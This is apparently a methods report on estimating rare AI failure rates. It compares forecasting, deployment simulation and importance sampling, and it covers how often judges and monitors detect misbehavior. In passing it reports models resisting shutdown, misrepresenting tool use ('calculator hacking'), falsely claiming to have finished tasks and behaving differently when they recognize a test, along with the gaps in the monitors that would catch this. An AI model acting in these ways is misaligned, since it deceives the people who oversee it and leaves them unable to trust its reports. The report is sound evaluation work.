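For worst-prompt risk, a typical Gumbel-tail forecast is wrong by a factor of about 50, and a typical log-normal forecast by a factor of more than 200. The Gumbel-tail method's average error falls from 2.0 orders of magnitude with an evaluation set of 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal forecast barely improves.

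An average doesn't show how uneven the errors are. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-prompt risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method underestimated it 72% of the time. Because the two methods tend to err in opposite directions, agreement between them is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between two methods that both tend to underestimate, although both methods use the same small sample.

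For behavior frequency, averaging the forecasts from 1,000 random evaluation sets reduced the Gumbel-tail error from 0.80 to 0.38, but the log-normal error only from 3.66 to 3.45. Averaging reduces error from random sampling but not bias, so nearly all of the log-normal error is bias.

Forecasts were closer when the probabilities were higher. The errors are measured in powers of ten, so they can't be large when both the forecast and the outcome are near 1. In one test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the keyword. Forecasts of worst-prompt risk had an average log error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest probability in the small set. Another test measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under various system prompts. The log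 errors were 0.06 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal method.

In all these tests, the small and large sets came from the same prompt generator, so the results show how well the method handles a change of scale but not a change of setting. Real users may write kinds of prompts that the generator never produces, and attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study such shifts.

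### Why the forecast usually runs high

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors of the Gumbel-tail forecast come from. They compare the forecast score with the highest score in the larger sample, so a positive error means that the forecast is too high:

error = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term comes from how the method estimates the rarity of the highest scores. In a sample of M prompts, it assumes that one prompt in M + 1 scores at least as high as the top one. The true rarity varies from sample to sample, and on a logarithmic scale it averages about one in 1.8 × M. For a sample of 1,000 prompts, the method therefore treats a top score that is typically one in 1,800 as one in 1,000. The error is smaller for each successive score below the top, so the fitted scores rise too quickly with the number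 of prompts and the forecast is usually too high.

The slope of the tail is the rise in score when the number of prompts grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If the larger sample is ten times as large as the small one, the average excess is 0.79 times this slope. In the earlier extrapolation example, where the exponent shrank by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, this excess would produce a forecast of about 4.8 × 10⁻³ for a worst-prompt risk of 2.2 × 10⁻³. The rank term could explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only a third of the time, and why their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

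The curvature term depends on the model. The forecast is too high if the highest scores rise more slowly than a straight line, and too low if they rise faster.

### A kind of prompt that the small sample lacks

The occupancy term always lowers the forecast relative to the outcome. It appears when deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of prompt and the small sample happens to contain none of them. If such prompts make up a share ε of the distribution, the chance that a sample of M prompts misses them while a deployment of N prompts includes at least one is

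(1 − ε)ᴹ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

Schwarzer and Niekum built a test in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts contain specially optimized attacks. If a small sample of 44 prompts and a larger one of 891 are drawn independently, there is about an 82% chance that the small sample contains no attacks and the larger one contains at least one.

The same problem arises with larger samples. If a kind of prompt has a frequency between one in 20,000 and one in 300,000, there is at least a 95% chance that it is absent from a sample of 1,000 prompts but appears in a deployment of a million. For a deployment of a billion, the range extends down to one in 300 million. Each tenfold increase in deployment size brings in new kinds of prompts that the small sample probably lacks, although Jones and colleagues suggest that their forecasts could be extended to billions of prompts with only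 slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

Schwarzer and Niekum note that when the sample lacks the rare kind, using more of the top scores, estimating their rarity differently or fitting a more flexible curve has no effect on the occupancy term. A developer could try all three on the same thousand prompts and get forecasts that agree but are all far too low.

They also found large underestimates on real prompts. They took about 85,600 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the median forecast from samples of 44 prompts was too low for all 11 models, by factors ranging from 5 to 246, with no clear trend by model size. Jones and colleagues never used samples as small as 44 prompts.

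The direction of the error could change as the sample grew. Schwarzer and Niekum made forecasts for a similar score from 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 prompts, each time for a deployment ten times as large. The average errors were −2.5, +0.4 and +3.4 respectively, in units of the tail's slope. They suggest that some scores have an upper limit and that the fitted line continues past it.

A developer therefore can't treat the usual overestimate as a safety margin. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, calls overprediction "the safety-favorable direction" in its abstract. The later version argues that an overestimate is not a reliable margin when its size depends on the shape of the tail and the length of the forecast.

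Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the typical error rose from 1.8 to 3.7 powers of ten when the small sample contained only the mildest prompts in the password game and the larger sample contained only the other kinds. They prove that two prompt distributions can be nearly identical by standard measures and still have very different worst prompts. An extra kind of prompt with a frequency of two in N is enough, because it hardly affects the average but will probably appear in a deployment of N prompts.

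The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its risks are easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest risk. It also improved the forecasts of five other extrapolation methods that the training had not used. But in the first training runs on toxic prompts, the models' replies degenerated into asterisks while the forecast error fell. A later version of the training changed the model much less and reduced the squared error on those prompts by a factor of about three. The training requires scores from large samples, so it is mainly useful to a developer who will later make many forecasts from small samples.

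### Predicting a real release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have compared forecasts with real deployments. They take conversations with an existing model, remove that model's last response, have the unreleased model write a new one, and use graders to count how many of the new responses fall into each of 20 categories of misbehavior. The share of bad responses in this simulation is the forecast, without any extrapolation. After the release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, and leaves out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

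The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error is a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors can be roughly ten times greater. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

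The simulation was better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a category of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, got seven right. In three of the six cases they missed, the tests showed no change because neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe answer to the prompts about extremism.

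A baseline that assumed GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 was harder to beat. The simulation's forecast was closer to the observed rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). The simulation did best when rates changed substantially. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

### Two forecasts that agreed before the release

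The simulation and the previous model's rate both give a forecast for GPT-5.4, and the two forecasts are within a factor of 1.5 of each other in 12 of the 20 categories. The simulation was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in five of those 12 categories and in four of the other eight. Agreement between the forecasts therefore provided little information about accuracy here, though 20 categories are too few to show that it is useless.

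In four categories, the two forecasts agreed with each other, but both were too low by more than a factor of 1.5. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Simulation | GPT-5.2's actual rate | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |

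The two forecasts are not independent, because both use conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and the same graders. Across all 20 categories, all nine of the simulation's errors larger than a factor of 1.5 were underestimates.

Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and comparing its simulated behavior with its real behavior. The model and the prompts are the same in both, so any difference must come from the simulated environment or from chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests the change in users' prompts between releases was a smaller problem, although the releases were only months apart.

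The comparison can't test the graders, because the forecast and the actual rate both depend on them.

### Simulated tools

Agents' environments are the hardest to reproduce because agents read files, run code and contact outside services. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model generate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees.

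To measure realism, the researchers showed a model based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

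This is good evidence that typical sessions look realistic, but little evidence that rare ones do, because a failure in one session in 100,000 would hardly affect the score. Williams and colleagues also note that the original session is less helpful when the new model takes a very different path, and a rare failure may involve such a path.

OpenAI has since used the method before a release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, in simulated programming sessions, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each showed misbehavior of the second-highest severity in 0.01% of cases and none of the highest. It also says that the simulated rates for ordinary conversations are sometimes significantly biased.

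### Old public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could be used instead. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and compared the rates in 19 categories with those in real use.

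In 95% of cases, the predictions were within a factor of 11 (1.04 powers of ten) of the actual rate. The actual rates ranged over four powers of ten, so the predictions could distinguish common problems from rare ones, but they could not support a precise claim about any one category. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

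This tests a change of setting, which the experiments by Jones and colleagues did not. The predictions were worst where the setting had changed most. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations without tools, and six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, had errors about 37 times as large as the others.

Sheahan and Carroll also found close agreement between two rankings of models, which they could not fully explain. They made the first by ranking models from several companies by how often a judge found any problem in the models' responses to WildChat prompts. The second came from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings had eleven models in common and put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

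The match could mean that ordinary conversations reveal a model's tendency toward serious misbehavior, or that Petri's overall score depends mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts, so that both rankings measure general quality. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. To find out, researchers could recalculate Petri's ranking from only the most serious failures and see whether it still matches the other ranking.

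### What can a later sample decide?

Suppose two estimators agree on a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, but the developer suspects that both missed a failure route and the true value is 10⁻⁵. The developer later collects 10⁷ outputs. The expected number of failures is 10 if the probability is 10⁻⁶ and 100 if it is 10⁻⁵. If failures are independent, the count has about a 97% chance of falling between 4 and 17 at 10⁻⁶, and about a 96% chance of falling between 80 and 120 at 10⁻⁵. A count of 39 or fewer favors 10⁻⁶, and a higher count favors 10⁻⁵. If the judge labels every output correctly, the chance of choosing the wrong value by this rule is less than one in a billion.

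A much smaller sample of a million outputs would be almost as useful. It would contain 1 failure on average if the failure rate were 10⁻⁶ and 10 if it were 10⁻⁵. Choosing the lower rate after 3 or fewer failures and the higher rate after 4 or more would be wrong only 1% to 2% of the time. But 100,000 outputs would not be enough, because even at the higher rate there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures.

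Smaller differences are harder to detect. With 10⁷ outputs, probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ give 10 and 20 expected failures, and the best cutoff for telling them apart picks the wrong probability 8% to 10% of the time. A sample that easily detects a tenfold error therefore can't confirm that an estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.5.

If failures come in clusters of ten, a sample of 10⁷ outputs contains about one cluster when the failure rate is 10⁻⁶ and about ten when it is 10⁻⁵. The sample is then only as informative about the failure rate as 10⁶ independent outputs.

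### When the judge misses failures

The count depends just as much on what the judge detects. OpenAI measured this for the monitor of its internal programming agents and reported the results in the GPT-5.5 system card. The monitor correctly flagged 97.6% of cases at the second-highest severity level, based on 21 known transcripts classified ten times each. For 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%.

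OpenAI imitated an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior by removing the description of a transcript's category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases high enough for routine human review, although it gave 95% of them at least the next rating down.

The table shows how many failures a developer would expect to find in 10⁷ outputs with detection rates like these. The last row is for a judge that detects only one failure in ten.

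| Share of failures detected | Expected count at 10⁻⁶ | Expected count at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 100 |
| 97.6% | 9.8 | 98 |
| 69% | 6.9 | 69 |
| 50% | 5 | 50 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 |

A count of 10 is equally consistent with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ if the judge is perfect and 10⁻⁵ if the judge detects a tenth of the failures. The database agent with the cleanup script is an example of the second case if the judge recognizes only typed deletions. The later sample would then appear to confirm the incorrect estimate of 10⁻⁶.

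Failures the judge misses can only lower the count, so 20 confirmed failures would be strong evidence against a probability of 10⁻⁶, which would produce 20 or more only 0.3% of the time. They would be evidence against 10⁻⁵ only if the developer knew the detection rate. If the judge detects at least 30% of failures, a probability of 10⁻⁵ would produce 20 or fewer confirmed failures at most 3.5% of the time, but if it detects 20%, the expected number is 20.

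A set of known failures gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Even if OpenAI's 21 transcripts were a random sample of serious cases, they would have a 5% chance of including no examples of a type that makes up 13% of such cases.

False alarms also distort the count. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 100,000 and nobody reads the flagged outputs, the expected counts become 110 and 200.

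### How far do the tests reach?

The rates in these tests are much higher than those in most claims about catastrophic risk, including the once-in-10-million failure that Williams and colleagues give as an example. A developer might want to claim much more, such as a less than 1% chance of any catastrophic failure in a year. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the figure Liu and colleagues cite for ChatGPT, the probability of such a failure would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁴ per message.

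| Test or claim | Rate |
|---|---|
| Worst prompt, Jones and colleagues | one prompt in 90,000 |
| Lowest measurable rate with WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll | one response in 100,000 |
| Lowest measurable rate in OpenAI's simulation | one message in 200,000 |
| Example of a catastrophic failure, Williams and colleagues | one conversation in 10 million |
| Less than a 1% chance of any failure in a year | one message in 90 trillion |

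The example catastrophic failure is 50 times rarer than the rarest event OpenAI's simulation can measure, and the yearly claim is more than eight powers of ten beyond it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three powers of ten, and their forecasts for the worst prompt were already typically off by a factor of about 50.

The simulation's accuracy for common misbehavior may not carry over to such rare failures. Its median error of 1.5 comes from categories with enough cases to count directly. A forecast at 10⁻⁷ would need importance sampling, splitting or extrapolation, and the release study tested none of these. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and correct for this afterwards, but that would introduce the coverage problems of importance sampling.

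A large company could test a forecast of 10⁻⁷ by counting failures. Observing ten would take about 100 million outputs, or roughly an hour of ChatGPT's traffic at the volume above. But the company could collect this sample only after release, so real users would experience the failures.

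## How can a comparison be designed so that agreement means something?

Before a release, most of the evidence about failure rates like 10⁻⁷ has to come from comparing estimates, and the comparison should give a shared error a real chance to show up as a disagreement. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down one target probability.
2. List every component that each estimator uses, and mark the overlaps.
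3. Set the tolerance and the number of runs.
4. Plant failures with known rates and check which methods find them.
5. Run the estimators, then replace one shared component at a time.
6. Report every run, including those that gave zero.

### One target and a list of components

A usable target specifies the model version and its sampling settings, the prompts, the environment, the definition of failure, and the unit, such as one message or one task. In an invented example, a company wants to know the probability that its email agent sends a customer's confidential file to an outsider while handling one request. It obtains three estimates:

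| | Importance sampling | Splitting | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Past requests | Past requests | Past requests |
| Environment | Simulated mailbox | Simulated mailbox | Simulated mailbox |
| Judge | Judge A | Judge A | Judge A |
| Progress score | None | Stages completed | Judge A's severity rating |
| Proposal | Steered model | None | None |
| Estimate | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

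All three methods share the prompts, the mailbox and the judge. The list should also record where each component came from. If the company trained two judges from the same base model on the same labels, the judges may miss the same leaks, so they are only partly independent.

### How close is close enough?

The company should choose its tolerance before it sees any results. If each estimate has a relative standard error of 17%, three accurate estimates are all within a factor of 1.5 of one another only about 79% of the time, compared with 90% for two. With a tolerance of 0.25 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.8, three accurate estimates agree about 95% of the time. The estimates in the table are at most 0.18 powers of ten apart, so they agree within this tolerance.

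Fixing the number of runs in advance stops a developer from adding runs until the estimates happen to match. The developer also needs 59 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error beyond the 95% limit that Yang and colleagues use. With 20 repeats, the chance is 64%.

Leaving out estimates of zero inflates the mean. If four repeats of an unbiased method give zero and a fifth gives 10⁻⁶, their mean is 2 × 10⁻⁷. Leaving out the zeros would raise it fivefold, to 10⁻⁶. An average of logarithms has to leave out zeros, because zero has no logarithm.

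### Planting failures

A planted failure is an artificial failure whose rate the developer knows. For example, a simulated mailbox could contain a forwarding rule that, when turned on, sends all mail to an outside address. An agent that turns the rule on leaks files without attaching any, so the count of completed stages stays at zero.

To find how often the agent switches the rule on, the company first puts the rule in every mailbox for 1,000 plain runs, and the agent switches it on in 100 of them. The company then puts the rule in only one mailbox in 10,000. The planted failure then has a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, which the company knows to within about 10% from the first 1,000 runs. The rule forwards mail to a dummy address, so the company can separate these leaks from real ones.

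Splitting by completed stages doesn't help find this leak. With 10,000 starting runs, it would miss the leak about 90% of the time. The leak would need a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 1,200 times the splitting estimate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, for splitting to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the other methods also can't reliably find such a leak, their agreement can't exclude an unknown route hundreds of times as common as the reported failure.

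Plain runs can narrow this gap. If the company judged a million of them and found no leaks, the total probability of all routes the judge recognizes would be below 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. That bound is still 12 times the splitting estimate.

The company should also plant a leak that goes through the usual stages, which every method should find. To test the judge for false alarms, the company can plant a harmless event that resembles a leak, such as sending a file to the customer's own outside address. Some of the planted events should stay hidden from the people who tune the methods, as Xun and colleagues did with their reference examples. A method that finds every planted leak may still miss a leak that takes a route nobody thought to test.

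### A second judge

The judge is the easiest shared component to replace, because a new judge can label the saved runs without changing their importance weights. Judge A is a language model that reads the whole run. Judge B is a program that checks whether any attachment sent to an outsider appears in a register of confidential files. Judge A flags 400 of the importance sampling runs, all with about the same weight. Judge B flags only 40 of those and no others, so the estimate falls from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸, a change of one power of ten, which is four times the tolerance.

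Because the three methods agree, the company can now claim that judge A would flag two or three requests in ten million, for these prompts and this simulated mailbox. It can also say that its estimate of real leaks changes by a factor of ten depending on which judge it uses.

The three methods that give a leak rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ do not independently confirm it, and their number does not make them outweigh judge B's lower figure, because all three rely on judge A to decide what counts as a leak. The lower figure is not a safe replacement either, because judge B checks only attachments and misses confidential text that the agent pastes into a message. The true rate could exceed even 3 × 10⁻⁷, since both judges could miss the same leaks.

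Reading some of the runs would settle much of this. Suppose staff confirm all 40 leaks that both judges flagged, then read 60 of the other 360 at random and find three real leaks, or 5%. The 360 runs represent a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, so the real leaks among them contribute an estimated 9 × 10⁻⁹. Adding the probability of the 40 confirmed leaks gives a revised estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁸, with a 95% interval of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, counting only the uncertainty about how many of the 360 are real.

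The company still needs a new search guided by the corrected definition. It designed the first search around judge A, and samples drawn for one definition can give poor estimates for another, as in the earlier toxicity test.

### Why replace one component at a time?

If the company had changed the judge and the proposal together, two errors could have cancelled. Suppose the new proposal samples a route the old one missed, which raises the estimate tenfold, while switching to judge B lowers it tenfold. The result would again be 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the company would think it had confirmed the original figure.

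Replacing one component at a time can also miss a problem. In the earlier database example, the script route raised the true probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. Suppose the sampler usually misses the script and the judge doesn't recognize deletions made through it. Replacing both the score and the judge with better ones raises the estimate to 10⁻⁵, but replacing either alone leaves it at 10⁻⁶, because the judge doesn't recognize the extra failures that a better score finds, and a better judge has no script failures in the sample to recognize.

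A reasonable compromise is to replace each component separately, then all of them together. With five components and two versions of each, this takes seven estimates, including the original, whereas testing every combination would take 32.

### Checks on the importance weights

Several tools can make importance sampling more reliable or warn that it has too few samples. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends drawing a share λ of the runs from the original distribution. The proposal becomes

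g(y) = λP(y) + (1 − λ)Q(y)

where P is the original model and Q is the altered one. Since g(y) is at least λP(y), no weight can exceed 1/λ. For a rare event, the variance is then at most about 1/λ times that of plain Monte Carlo. With λ = 0.1, the largest possible weight is 10, however long the output is, unlike with the token-by-token mixing of Angell and colleagues.

This protection can add little error. Hesterberg estimated the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.326, which is 1%. Taking 10% of the draws from the original distribution increased the mean squared error by about 10%, and taking half nearly doubled it. Even then, the error was 19 times smaller than with plain Monte Carlo. Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

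A defensive mixture also gives an upper limit on the target probability when the sample contains no failures. The proposal produces failures at least λ times as often as the original model, so if n runs produce none, the target probability is below about 3/(λn) at 95% confidence. Without the mixture, a sample with no failures gives no such limit.

But limiting the weights doesn't help the sampler find a missing route. In the earlier example with two routes through normal draws, setting λ = 0.1 would cut the neglected route's weights from over 10¹¹ to at most 10, but the route would still appear only about once in three million runs, so a typical estimate would be as low as before.

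A developer who has several candidate proposals and doesn't know which is best can mix them. Owen and Zhou combine the mixture with control variates, which are corrections based on quantities whose averages are already known. With four proposals in equal shares, the variance is at most four times what the best one would give with the same total number of runs. In *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, He and Owen (2014) build on this result. They note that equal shares are conservative when there are many proposals, and they optimize the shares instead. A route that every proposal neglects will still rarely appear in the mixture's runs.

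Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of runs needed is roughly exp(D), where D is the KL divergence of the proposal from the original model's distribution over failures. The earlier rule of thumb, exp(forward KL)/r, is based on this result. The rule works well when the log-weights of genuine failures cluster around their average.

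The database agent is an example where they don't. The formula gives about 60,000 runs, but even 200,000 would contain less than one script failure on average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact condition that explains the gap. The number of runs must be much larger than the weight of a failure drawn at random from the original model, divided by the target probability. A script failure has a weight of about 2, so this ratio is 2/10⁻⁵, or 200,000. The average used in the formula is lower because it includes the password failures, whose weights are tiny.

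A developer can't calculate either number without knowing about the script. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this and prove that the usual substitute, a variance calculated from the sample, can indicate convergence far too early. They suggest measuring the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeats. If the share is small, such as below 1%, no single run dominates the estimate.

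They also give a counterexample. Suppose a sampler draws uniformly from a million points, but one point carries just over half the true probability. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss that point. All the weights are then equal, so the largest share is 0.1%, but the estimate is about half the correct value. A typical sample of 1,000 runs for the database agent passes the same way, with 125 equal weights and a largest share of 0.8%.

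Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights. Its shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is, and the variance is finite if k is below 0.5. They also replace the largest weights with values from the fitted distribution. As a rule of thumb, they say this needs 10^(1/(1−k)) draws, which is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 100,000 at 0.8. With more than about 2,000 draws, they treat estimates with k above 0.7 as unreliable.

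This check can reveal a problem even when the weights have a known upper limit. In one test with 1,024 dimensions, the limit was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight in a sample of 10,000, and the estimated k correctly showed that the sample was too small.

Vehtari and colleagues concede that someone could construct a case where the tail looks thin but isn't, but say they have seen one in practice only in very small samples. Their examples come mainly from Bayesian statistics. A missed failure route closely resembles such a case, since the failures in the sample can all have the same weight. A developer should also keep the original weights, because smoothing could shrink a single huge weight that is the only sign of a missed route.

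### What a disagreement can reveal

The direction of a disagreement often suggests where to look first.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling is far below splitting | The proposal neglects a route | Calculate the weights of the failures that splitting found |
| Most repeats are low and a few are very high | The score or proposal neglects a route | Read the failures behind the high estimates |
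| Extrapolation is above both sampling methods | The curve continues past the score's upper limit, or the fit has an upward bias | Test the curve at a rate that is easy to count |
| Extrapolation is below both sampling methods | The prompt sample lacks a risky kind, or the last step is easier than the earlier ones | Look at which prompts and steps led to failures |
| All estimates move together when the judge changes | False alarms or misses | Read the runs on which the judges differ |

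The first check in the table needs only one failure that the proposal undersamples. For the database agent, a single script failure would have 250,000 times the weight of a password failure. Xun and colleagues criticize earlier studies that measured a sampler's coverage from its own samples, because those samples can omit failures that the sampler rarely produces. Using failures found by another method avoids this particular problem.

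Averaging the estimates would hide this information. The mean of 2 × 10⁻⁷ from judge A and 2 × 10⁻⁸ from judge B is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which matches neither estimate. Giving more weight to precise estimates can be worse. Suppose importance sampling misses the script and gives 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 8%, while 100,000 plain runs contain one failure and give 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 100%. Weighting by the inverse of the variance gives 1.0006 × 10⁻⁶, which almost erases the only sign of the script. A developer should average all the repeats of one unbiased method, including the high ones, but report different methods separately.

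If the disagreement remains unexplained and an underestimate could lead to an unsafe release, the developer should report the highest credible estimate, because most sampling errors are underestimates. This adds little error when the methods are accurate, since the highest of three estimates with relative standard errors of 17% is on average only about 14% too high.

Parulekar and Liu likewise conclude that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer methods that overestimate, while a less biased method may be better where false alarms do serious harm. The email company should therefore report 3 × 10⁻⁷ until its staff have read the disputed runs. Once they show that most of judge A's flags are false, the company has no reason to keep the higher figure.

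### Tuning until the estimates match

Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy if one method was adjusted after a mismatch until it matched the other. Suppose a developer keeps the first estimate and tries 20 settings for the second method. In the earlier calculation, a wrong pair without a shared error agreed 5% of the time. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one match rises to 64% if the errors from different settings are independent. An accurate pair would almost certainly match, so a match raises the probability of accuracy from 0.6 to only 0.70, instead of 0.96. With 50 attempts, it would rise to only 0.62.

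Tuning one method to match another also makes them share errors. If the first estimate is ten times too low, the developer will choose the setting that makes the second one ten times too low as well. A reader of the final report would then see two different methods with matching results, and couldn't tell that one had been tuned to match the other.

Looking for bugs only after a mismatch has a similar effect, because it removes the errors that separate the estimates and leaves the ones they share. Developers should check the code just as carefully after a match. If they find a bug, they can fix it, test the fix on planted failures, and repeat the comparison with new samples. They should report the original mismatch too.

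Developers need to tune their methods, but they can do it on planted failures and on token events with known probabilities. They should then fix the settings before estimating the real target.

### Is enough separation possible?

The estimators can be independent even though they all have to run the same AI model, because the model is part of the target and using it is not an error in itself. It becomes a problem if the tested copy differs from the deployed one, or if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

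A developer can even check some calculations that involve the model by comparing an importance sampling estimate with a splitting estimate. If errors in the reported token probabilities made the ratio between the original model and the proposal 0.1% too high at each of 2,000 tokens, the importance weights would be about 7.4 times too large. Splitting with real copies doesn't use these probabilities, so the two estimates would disagree.

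The resources required are a stronger objection to replacing some components than others. A new judge can reuse saved runs, but a new score requires another round of splitting. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 140 million runs to estimate a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ with a relative standard error of 17%. Even if each of the six replacement estimates took 100,000 runs, together they would need less than 1% of that. Most of the resources go into the staff time needed to build the replacements and read the disputed runs.

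If a second environment is too expensive to build, the email company could still vary the one it has, for example by doubling the share of mailboxes that contain forwarding rules. If the estimated leak rate nearly doubles, most of the risk depends on those rules, and the company needs to find out how common they are in real mailboxes.
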